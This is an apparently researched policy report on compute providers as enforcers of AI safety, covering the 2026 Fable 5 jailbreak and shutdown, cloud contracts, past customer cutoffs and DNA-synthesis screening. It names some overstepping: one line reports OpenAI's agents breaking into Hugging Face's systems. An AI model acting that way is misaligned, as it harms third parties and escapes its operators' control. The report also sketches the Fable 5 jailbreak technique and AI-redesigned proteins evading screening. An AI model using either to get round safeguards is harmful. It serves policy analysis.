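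Providers could instead watch for unusual surges in inference. Goemans and colleagues think this might reveal some misuse, such as a large automated search for software flaws, but doubt that such a search would reliably stand out from legitimate work. More detailed monitoring would mean examining the content of people's conversations with AI models, which raises much harder privacy and contractual problems than counting chip-hours.

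Downloadable models are the hardest case because once a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can run them on their own hardware or on any cloud that accepts them, and can often retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Refusing service to the original developer has no effect on those copies. A provider could make its customers promise, before training starts, not to publish a model without a safety certificate. It would notice a breach at once, but other people would already have the files, so cutting off the developer could only punish the breach.

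## Amazon, Anthropic and the financial ties between clouds and AI developers

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on a new model from Anthropic, a large customer in which Amazon also owns a stake. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told senior US officials. Within about a day, the government had forced the model offline. No account of the episode describes Amazon or any other provider withholding compute.

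### From a test to a shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

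Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers, were a concern. The account of the calls relies on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

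Other reports differ on the details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The source for Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon did not confirm the conversations, but its spokesperson said that governments often sought the company's advice on security risks and that it did not share the details.

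At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. Export controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, but US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

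### Disagreements about the danger and the warning

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* played down the jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Government officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic had given Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

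Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the report could repeat the test. There was also separate evidence that the safeguards had weaknesses. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a researcher at the UK government's AI testing institute, whose team had developed its own jailbreak within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5.

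The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix or withdraw the model.

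Amazon's warning was probably not the only cause. Nolan (2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so Jassy's call may have affected the timing more than the outcome.

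### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

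Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, for which there had been no agreed standard in June. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A compute provider could use such a scale in a contract, for example by requiring a developer to fix any jailbreak above a certain level within a week.

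### A warning instead of a refusal

In Kraakman's terms, Amazon acted as a whistleblower rather than a bouncer. Without cutting off Anthropic's access to chips, it could still have stopped offering Fable 5 through its own cloud, where it sells access to Anthropic's models. None of the reports describes Amazon doing so before the government's order.

Amazon learned of the problem by using the model, rather than from anything it could observe in its data centres. Other customers with skilled researchers could have found the same thing. Being a large cloud company mattered more afterwards, because Jassy was already talking to the White House and could reach the Treasury Secretary within hours.

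The procedure was much worse than the one a company gets before Nasdaq delists it. Anthropic lost its two newest models for more than two weeks on the basis of a letter that did not specify the government's concern. In its statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a transparent and fair process set out in law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

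Amazon's motive is uncertain. The company described such conversations as ordinary security advice. Herrera and Nolan report that the warning came up almost by accident. They say it is unclear whether Jassy expected it to lead to export controls, though Jassy almost certainly knew how strained Anthropic's relations with the administration were. Axios asked why Amazon would disrupt a company in which it was a major investor, but had no answer. If the sources are right that Jassy was also concerned about other developers' models, that fits the security explanation better than an attempt to harm Anthropic alone.

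Amazon did not have to give up any revenue for the phone call, and it kept its contract with Anthropic. The case shows that a provider with a large investment in a developer may still report a concern. It is much weaker evidence that a provider would refuse service, which would cost far more.

### Who supplies and owns the leading developers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing power at face value, including maximum amounts that buyers may never spend. OpenAI and Anthropic are by far the largest buyers. Other leading developers rely mainly on hardware that they or their parent companies own:

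| Developer | Main suppliers | Suppliers with a stake | Signed contracts | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon | Microsoft, Amazon | $730.4 billion | Amount not public |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | $671.5 billion | Leases chips from Broadcom |
| Meta | Mostly itself | None comparable | $65.2 billion | Large data centres |
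| Google | Itself | Same company | Few needed | Its own chips and data centres |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, its parent | SpaceX | Few needed | Enough to rent some to Anthropic |

OpenAI has contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has contracts worth $248 billion with OpenAI and Anthropic together, of which about $138 billion must come from OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in the company. OpenAI has not had to publish its contracts, so the cancellation terms for most of them are unknown.

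Google has its own hardware, so other providers have little control over it. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of that went to AI, but few developers could spend as much. If only providers enforced safety conditions, the conditions would mainly affect OpenAI and Anthropic.

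### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic is the best documented case because of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments. The amounts in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The last column, from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compares the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's total revenue.

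| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 63% |

Anthropic must pay the first three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, except that it can also end parts of the Microsoft deal if the capacity they cover is never delivered. A cloud company that cut off Anthropic without a contractual right to do so could therefore free it from tens of billions of dollars in payments. A provider that wants to refuse service on safety grounds needs to include that right in the contract first.

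The amendment puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is well above AIStockWire's count. Anthropic will not necessarily have to pay either amount, because some contracts set a minimum, others set a maximum, and others depend on deliveries years from now.

The large clouds could lose Anthropic's payments without much damage to their overall revenue, but smaller suppliers could not. Akamai has a seven-year contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, and the contract's yearly value is equivalent to 39% of Akamai's revenue. The yearly value of Nscale's contract is about 23 times its revenue. A company in Nscale's position would find it very hard to enforce a safety condition against Anthropic.

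SpaceX can end its deal with Anthropic most easily. Once initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. But SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through SpaceXAI, so outsiders might doubt its motives if it cancelled on safety grounds. SpaceX would also give up around $3.1 billion a month by cancelling.

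### What the suppliers own

Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, about 18 times the $13 billion it had put in by June. The investment consists of non-voting shares and loans that convert into shares. The agreements limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, though each company can waive its own limit. Neither Amazon nor Google has voting rights, so they can't use their shares to demand a more cautious board.

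Google and Amazon have both conditionally promised Anthropic more money. Google will provide up to $20 billion, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. The conditions that Zinner describes concern growth, not safety, but an investor that can tie its money to growth targets could also tie it to a safety test. Withholding an instalment would be a milder penalty than switching off chips, and it would not interrupt service to Anthropic's users.

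In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, based on information the agency had ordered the companies to provide. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies also gained shares of revenue, rights to be consulted on some decisions, and access to sensitive technical and business information.

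The agency's staff were mainly worried about competition, including the cost to developers of changing clouds, but the same rights also affect safety. A partner that sees a developer's plans may learn of a problem that it could not detect from power use or billing records, but it also has more reason to keep the problem quiet. The NASD had a similar conflict of interest because the dealers it policed also controlled it.

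Outsiders can't easily see how large these interests are. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's filings with those of its partners and found 18 financial or commercial ties, only four of which both sides named. Alphabet describes one large customer in its filings as "a private company". Anthropic's list of principal shareholders covers only voting stock, so it leaves out Amazon and Google. An agency supervising cloud companies would need to make them report their stakes in each developer, including loans that could turn into shares.

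### When refusing service pays

Suppose a provider cares only about its own finances. It will refuse service when

expected harm avoided that would fall on the provider > lost margin + lost equity value.

The left side is the fall in the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost to the provider. Lost margin is the profit the provider would have earned from the contract. Lost equity value is the fall in the value of the provider's investment in the developer when the developer loses its chips. Harm to anyone else counts only if the provider has to pay for it.

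Amazon's $110.0 billion contract shows how large these amounts can be. Its cloud division earned $17.77 billion in operating profit on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), a margin of 38.6%. The other assumptions are only illustrations:

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost margin | Amazon loses the whole contract, earns the same margin on it as on its other cloud sales, and cannot rent the chips to anyone else | $42.5 billion |
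| Lost equity value | Amazon's stake in Anthropic falls by 10% | $23.9 billion |
| Total cost of refusing | Sum of the two | $66.4 billion |
| Cost to Amazon of a disaster | Amazon loses its whole stake and another $61.3 billion in lawsuits and business | $300 billion |

Cutting off Anthropic would pay for Amazon only if it lowered the chance of a disaster by more than 22 percentage points. If Amazon expected this to reduce the chance from 5% to 1%, refusing would cost it $66.4 billion and avoid an expected loss of only $12 billion, so it would keep the contract. If the same disaster cost the world $3 trillion, refusing would avoid $120 billion in expected harm, which could make it worthwhile for the public even though Amazon would lose money.

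The gap could be even wider if Anthropic moved the work to another cloud, because Amazon would lose the business and the danger would hardly fall. Refusing is far more worthwhile for a provider if the others will refuse too, but antitrust law may prevent them from promising each other to do so.

A temporary suspension is much cheaper. One month of the contract is worth about $0.9 billion, including about $0.35 billion in profit at the same margin. If Amazon's stake fell by 1%, the total cost would be about $2.7 billion. That would be worth paying if the suspension lowered the chance of disaster by even one percentage point, for instance because Anthropic used the month to fix a dangerous fault. This assumes Amazon's contract allows the suspension.

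### Why the ties might encourage caution

An investor has more to lose from a disaster than a supplier with no shares. In the example, if Amazon had no stake in Anthropic, a disaster would cost it only $61.3 billion. Refusing service would cost it $23.9 billion less, because it would have no shares to lose value, but it would still give up $42.5 billion in profit. To justify that loss, refusal would have to reduce the probability of disaster by 69 percentage points, instead of 22 with the stake. Owning shares therefore makes Amazon more willing to refuse, at least when the danger could destroy Anthropic.

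For smaller harms, Amazon's stake could discourage it from acting. A jailbreak that helps some criminals break into a few companies would probably not ruin Anthropic, so the stake would be safe if Amazon did nothing, while acting could lower its value. The argument also depends on managers giving proper weight to an unlikely disaster, even though they see changes in Anthropic's value much sooner. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its investment, Fortune reported. That is almost as much as its whole cloud division earned in the third quarter.

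Reputational and legal risks could also make a provider careful. Customers might leave a cloud company that had knowingly supplied the chips for a catastrophe, and victims would look for a defendant with enough money to pay. It is uncertain how far a court would hold the provider responsible. A small neocloud would have less reason to worry about a very large claim, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

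The shortage of compute also strengthens providers' position. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing AI chips constantly and that "customers are gobbling it up". If Amazon could rent Anthropic's capacity to others at the same price, it would lose no margin, and the reduction in risk needed in the example would fall from 22 percentage points to 8. Finding new customers may be harder than this assumes, because Anthropic has agreed to use many of Amazon's own chips, and other developers might have to adapt their software to them. The contract also lasts until 2036, and nobody knows whether the shortage will last that long.

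Developers pay high prices when they need more compute quickly. Rijo reported that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. A developer that lost a supplier would probably face similar prices. But Anthropic did find the capacity, so scarcity made buying elsewhere more expensive, not impossible.

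### Circular financing

Some suppliers fund their customers' purchases from them, an arrangement known as circular financing. Amazon's promised instalments to Anthropic work partly in this way, because they become available as Anthropic takes more capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements.

In a more direct arrangement, Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The debt normally carries 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the balance each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

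A supplier that cuts off a developer it has lent to may lose future sales and make its earlier loans harder to recover. Its own lenders may also object. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more in cash than it brought in during the year to September 2026, mainly because of its investment in AI. Smaller providers have fewer other businesses to rely on.

In late November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion in bonds that year. If a cloud company cut off OpenAI or Anthropic for long, the developer might miss payments to its other suppliers, some of which might then struggle to repay their own debts. A government agency could hesitate to order a cutoff for this reason.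 Short suspensions, or limits on new training runs only, would be easier to use because the developer could keep serving customers and paying its bills.

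## Suppliers that have refused customers

Cloud companies have cut off customers before, in one case with little more than a day's notice. The best-known cases involved a website of leaked documents, a social network and a military intelligence unit. None of these customers was worth nearly as much to its provider as OpenAI or Anthropic would be. Many companies that make DNA to order have gone further and check every order against a common standard.

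### WikiLeaks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, so WikiLeaks moved the site to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which could withstand such attacks. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December. Senator Joe Lieberman, whose staff had contacted Amazon about the site, claimed credit for its removal.

Amazon denied that a government inquiry or the attacks had prompted the decision. In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), it said that WikiLeaks had broken several terms of service, including one that required customers to "own or otherwise control all of the rights to the content" and to ensure that it would not injure anyone. Amazon said the cables could endanger innocent people. WikiLeaks called the company cowardly and accused it of lying about its reasons, according to *WikiLeaks accuses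 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

Amazon's argument about rights was weak, because US copyright law does not protect documents that federal officials write as part of their work. The rule against causing injury fitted better, but it was vague enough to cover much ordinary journalism. Amazon's statement did not mention a warning or a chance to take down particular documents. Even if Lieberman's office influenced the decision, WikiLeaks had no official order to challenge, and it does not appear to have sued Amazon. It quickly found another host, and exchange4media's *Amazon defends kicking WikiLeaks, says it was endangering innocents* (2010) reported that it was on its third server by 4 December.

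### Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, removed as few posts as it could. AWS had hosted it since 2018. After supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple dropped Parler from their app stores, but people who already had the app could keep using it (*Dead end for Parler*, The Christian Science Monitor). On 9 January AWS emailed Parler to say it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective way of complying with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler later acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

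Parler sued on 11 January, hours after going offline, and asked a federal court to restore its service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later. Her ruling in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) shows how much freedom a cloud company can give itself by contract.

Parler relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a serious breach before the other could end the agreement. But the next clause let AWS end the agreement immediately whenever AWS had the right to suspend service, and another section let AWS suspend any customer that broke the agreement. Parler did not deny that posts on its site violated AWS's acceptable-use policy, so the judge thought its contract claim was unlikely to succeed.

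Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired to help Parler's rival Twitter. Parler had no evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. Parler did not claim a violation of its free speech rights, which the US Constitution protects only against the government.

The ruling was preliminary, and Parler's failure to dispute the breach made the case easy. A frontier developer accused of skipping a safety test would probably deny it, and a full trial could take years. The developer might have to manage without the chips until then, because courts usually order service restored before trial only if money could not make up for the harm. Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction" but conceded that damages could compensate for much of the harm.

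Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller host, SkySilk, after about five weeks offline. In March it dropped the federal case and sued Amazon in state court.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The company said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September it said it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

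In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had used the company's own records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and had not looked at any of the ministry's stored data. The records showed, for example, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider investigating an AI developer would have a similar problem. Its own records might support an allegation about a training run, but the allegation would probably have to come from someone else, such as a whistleblower at the developer.

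Microsoft notified the ministry late in the week before the announcement, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also discussed the decision with the ministry, but no outside body could hear an appeal. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to AWS. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment.

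Microsoft withdrew some services from Israel but continued its cybersecurity work for the country. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups acknowledged the withdrawal but kept pressing the company to avoid contributing to rights abuses. An AI compute provider could also withdraw partially, by refusing a developer chips for a new training run while still supplying the compute needed to serve the developer's existing users.

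In all three cases, the provider acted after publicity or political pressure. Amazon said it had been reporting violent posts to Parler for weeks, but it suspended the account only after the riot. A provider that waits for a scandal would be of little use against a dangerous training run, which can finish before anyone outside the developer knows about it.

### What providers' terms say now

AWS's acceptable-use policy dates from July 2021 and bans six kinds of activity, including fraud, spam and hacking. The ban most relevant to AI safety covers using the service "to threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". A developer that carelessly trains a dangerous model is not clearly doing any of those things.

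AWS's standard customer agreement, updated on 1 June 2026, is more useful because it allows immediate suspension if a customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". That would let AWS suspend a customer whose AI agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, if AWS found out about it.

AWS's customer agreement now protects customers somewhat better than it did when AWS suspended Parler. AWS can end the agreement immediately for a breach only if the customer cannot fix the problem or has not done so within 30 days of being suspended. But AWS can still end it for any reason with 30 days' notice, and accepts no liability for a customer's lost profits. AWS can also change the terms by posting a new version on its website, so it could easily add a safety condition for ordinary customers.

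The *Acceptable Use Policy* of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, gives the company even more discretion. CoreWeave can suspend or terminate a customer that it decides "in its good faith discretion" has broken the policy, even by accident. Customers need written permission to mine cryptocurrency, but not to train a frontier model. The *Acceptable use policy* of Nebius, another neocloud, allows suspension without prior notice for illegal, harmful or fraudulent activity. The October 2025 version of Google's policy contains similarly general bans.

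Neither AWS's nor CoreWeave's policy sets a safety condition on training a frontier model. Both companies could try to impose one through their broad rules on harm, but a developer could reasonably object that nobody had told it which tests to run.

### What the largest customers negotiate

Standard terms matter less for frontier developers, which negotiate their own contracts. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, takes away most of the discretion that CoreWeave has over ordinary customers. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is less restrictive:

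| | Standard policy | Contract with Meta | Contract with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When CoreWeave can suspend service | Any violation of the policy | Emergency maintenance, threats to its network, government orders, unpaid bills | Agreed outages, events beyond its control, legal orders, binding demands from its regulators, unpaid bills |
| Whether it can end the contract over misuse | Yes | Yes, if Meta does not fix a serious breach after notice | No |

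If OpenAI uses the chips illegally or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate this Agreement" for that reason. Its only remedy is to make OpenAI cover the cost of claims that third parties bring against CoreWeave. If a court or the police order a suspension, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order. CoreWeave has no right to examine OpenAI's data for legal problems, but it can record how much of its capacity is in use, which would help it estimate training compute.

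A supervising agency could still use the contract's exception for regulators, which allows suspension to comply with a legally binding demand from an agency with authority over CoreWeave. A private self-regulator might not count as such an agency, and a voluntary agreement among providers would not qualify. A law on certificate enforcement would therefore work better with this contract if the government agency itself ordered providers to stop serving a developer that had lost its certificate.

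If CoreWeave ends its contract with Meta because Meta has not fixed a serious breach, Meta owes the fees for the rest of the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the reserved machines or renting them to someone else. A provider with a similar clause would lose much less money by refusing an unsafe developer, as long as the developer could still pay. The clause would not protect the value of any shares the provider owned in the developer.

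### Musk's promise to reclaim compute

SpaceX has come closer than any other provider to publicly making access to its compute conditional on safety. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described its terms in two posts in May 2026, just after the company agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic the week before and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but could take the chips back if a company's AI acted in ways "that harm humanity".

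Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release left out this condition. Simon Willison, a software developer who quoted the posts, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk did not describe a test that Anthropic had to pass or a way to appeal.

SpaceX also has commercial reasons to want the chips back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted that a short lease would let SpaceX reclaim them if it needed more capacity for its own Grok models. The meetings before the deal may have been a real check on Anthropic's practices, but SpaceX, a competitor, held them privately and published no findings.

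No provider is publicly known to have refused compute to a frontier developer on safety grounds. Providers may have turned developers away in private negotiations, which both sides usually keep secret. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, even the contract's existence is confidential. But a provider would find it very hard to hide cutting off a large developer's existing service.

### How DNA companies screen orders

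Researchers can send a DNA sequence to a company, which then builds the DNA chemically. Someone with enough skill could use such DNA to make a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a London apartment, which drew attention to the lack of safeguards. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a group of biology researchers, describes the incident.

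The five largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. They had about 80% of the market between them, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Members follow a common protocol for every order:

1. The company compares the complete sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one international gene database. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes this step.
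2. It verifies who the customer is.
3. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen, a specialist reviews the order, and the company checks that the customer is a legitimate laboratory with a good reason to want the DNA.
4. It refuses the order if the answers are unsatisfactory, and reports suspicious requests to the authorities.
5. It keeps records of orders in case investigators need them later.

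A match does not automatically lead to a refusal, because vaccine researchers often need DNA from dangerous viruses. Smallpox is an exception. Since a 2017 update, members have agreed not to make any sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus.

The consortium had 23 members by 2022. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts its share of the industry at roughly 80%, the same as in 2009. Some companies outside it may screen orders anyway, but they have not promised the consortium that they will.

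DNA suppliers that screen orders have higher costs than those that don't. Suppose a specialist's review costs $100 and one order in 20 needs it. Screening then adds an average of $5 per order, which is 0.5% of the price of a $1,000 order but 10% of a $50 one. DNA has become much cheaper since 2009, while a specialist's time has not, so the disadvantage has probably grown. A company that skips the review can also deliver sooner.

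### Tests of the screening

New members have to demonstrate that they can screen orders, but EBRC reports that the consortium does not retest them later. A company could therefore let its software fall behind without losing its membership. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, describes two sets of sequences used in the entry tests, a small set of controlled sequences and a set of 1,000 that were mostly not controlled. Neither set was meant to be comprehensive, and both were significantly out of date.

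More realistic tests have found serious gaps in screening. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers and that 36 had shipped them. The test was hard because the researchers tried to avoid detection, but a terrorist would do the same. The failures extended beyond a few careless companies outside the consortium.

AI has also made screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that it had used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar to screening software. Existing tools missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested this only on computers and did not make the proteins. Screening can improve quickly when someone looks for its weaknesses, but only at companies that install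 the updates.

### US rules on DNA screening

The US Department of Health and Human Services published guidance on screening in 2010, but companies do not have to follow it. In February, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) described screening as still voluntary. It argues that uniform standards would support innovation and make it harder for established companies to shape the rules for their own benefit. Requiring every company to screen would also remove most of the cost advantage of not screening.

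The government has instead tried to use its research funding to encourage screening. Under a White House framework from April 2024, federally funded researchers would have had to buy DNA only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Government experts have also worked on technical improvements, including with EBRC, which published *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025).

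The same approach could work for AI. The government could buy AI services only from developers that trained their models with providers that check safety certificates. A developer with few government customers could ignore the condition, but the largest developers would have a reason to comply.

### Why DNA companies could adopt a standing rule

DNA companies had several advantages that compute providers lack. The most important is that a company has to read a DNA sequence to make it, while a cloud company can supply the chips for a customer's model without looking at the model.

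Governments had also published lists of dangerous pathogens, so the companies did not have to decide what was dangerous. Some cases are still difficult, such as a harmless gene that a dangerous virus shares with its relatives, but a specialist has a list to start from. There is no comparable list of unsafe training runs. A safety certificate could serve the same purpose, because a provider would only need to check whether a developer had one.

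A DNA company loses little by refusing a suspicious order, while a cloud company that refuses a customer could lose a contract worth over $100 billion. The five founding DNA companies also controlled most of the market, so each knew that most of its competitors would follow the same rule. Antitrust law would make such an agreement riskier for compute providers.

A standing rule is also fairer to customers. A researcher who wants DNA from a regulated virus can find out in advance what evidence the supplier will ask for. By contrast, AWS gave Parler little more than a day's notice before cutting off its service. If a compute provider asked for a certificate with every order above a certain size, a developer could obtain one before signing a contract or starting training, and the provider would not have to rely on newspapers to report problems.

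Even so, customers can get around DNA screening in ways that AI developers could copy. They can order from a company outside the consortium or split a sequence among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless-looking piece. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. Unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine, nobody outside the laboratory has to approve what it makes, just as no cloud company has to approve what a developer trains in its own data centre.

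## The 2026 plans for an AI self-regulator

A compute provider that checks safety certificates needs another organization to issue them. During 2026, researchers, AI companies and US officials proposed several bodies that could do so, most of them modelled on FINRA. Congress had created none of them by early December. Developers' main commitments to the government were then in a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies.

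### From the first proposal to the accord

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI on 29 April. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join the SRO. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, would become the SRO. Every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged to the Forum, but it had no legal authority over its members. Thomas argued that a developer that is careful alone is at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

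In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation. As Thomas summarises them, Google adopted FINRA's structure and called its version a "FARO". OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Anthropic suggested using a combination of financial measures to decide which companies the rules should cover. That month the government restricted Anthropic's newest models and pressed OpenAI to change its latest one before release, so both had new reasons to want a more predictable system.

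Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July calling for an industry-funded standards body. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that even rivals such as Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which would also have given a role in setting standards to Wall Street firms worried about hacking.

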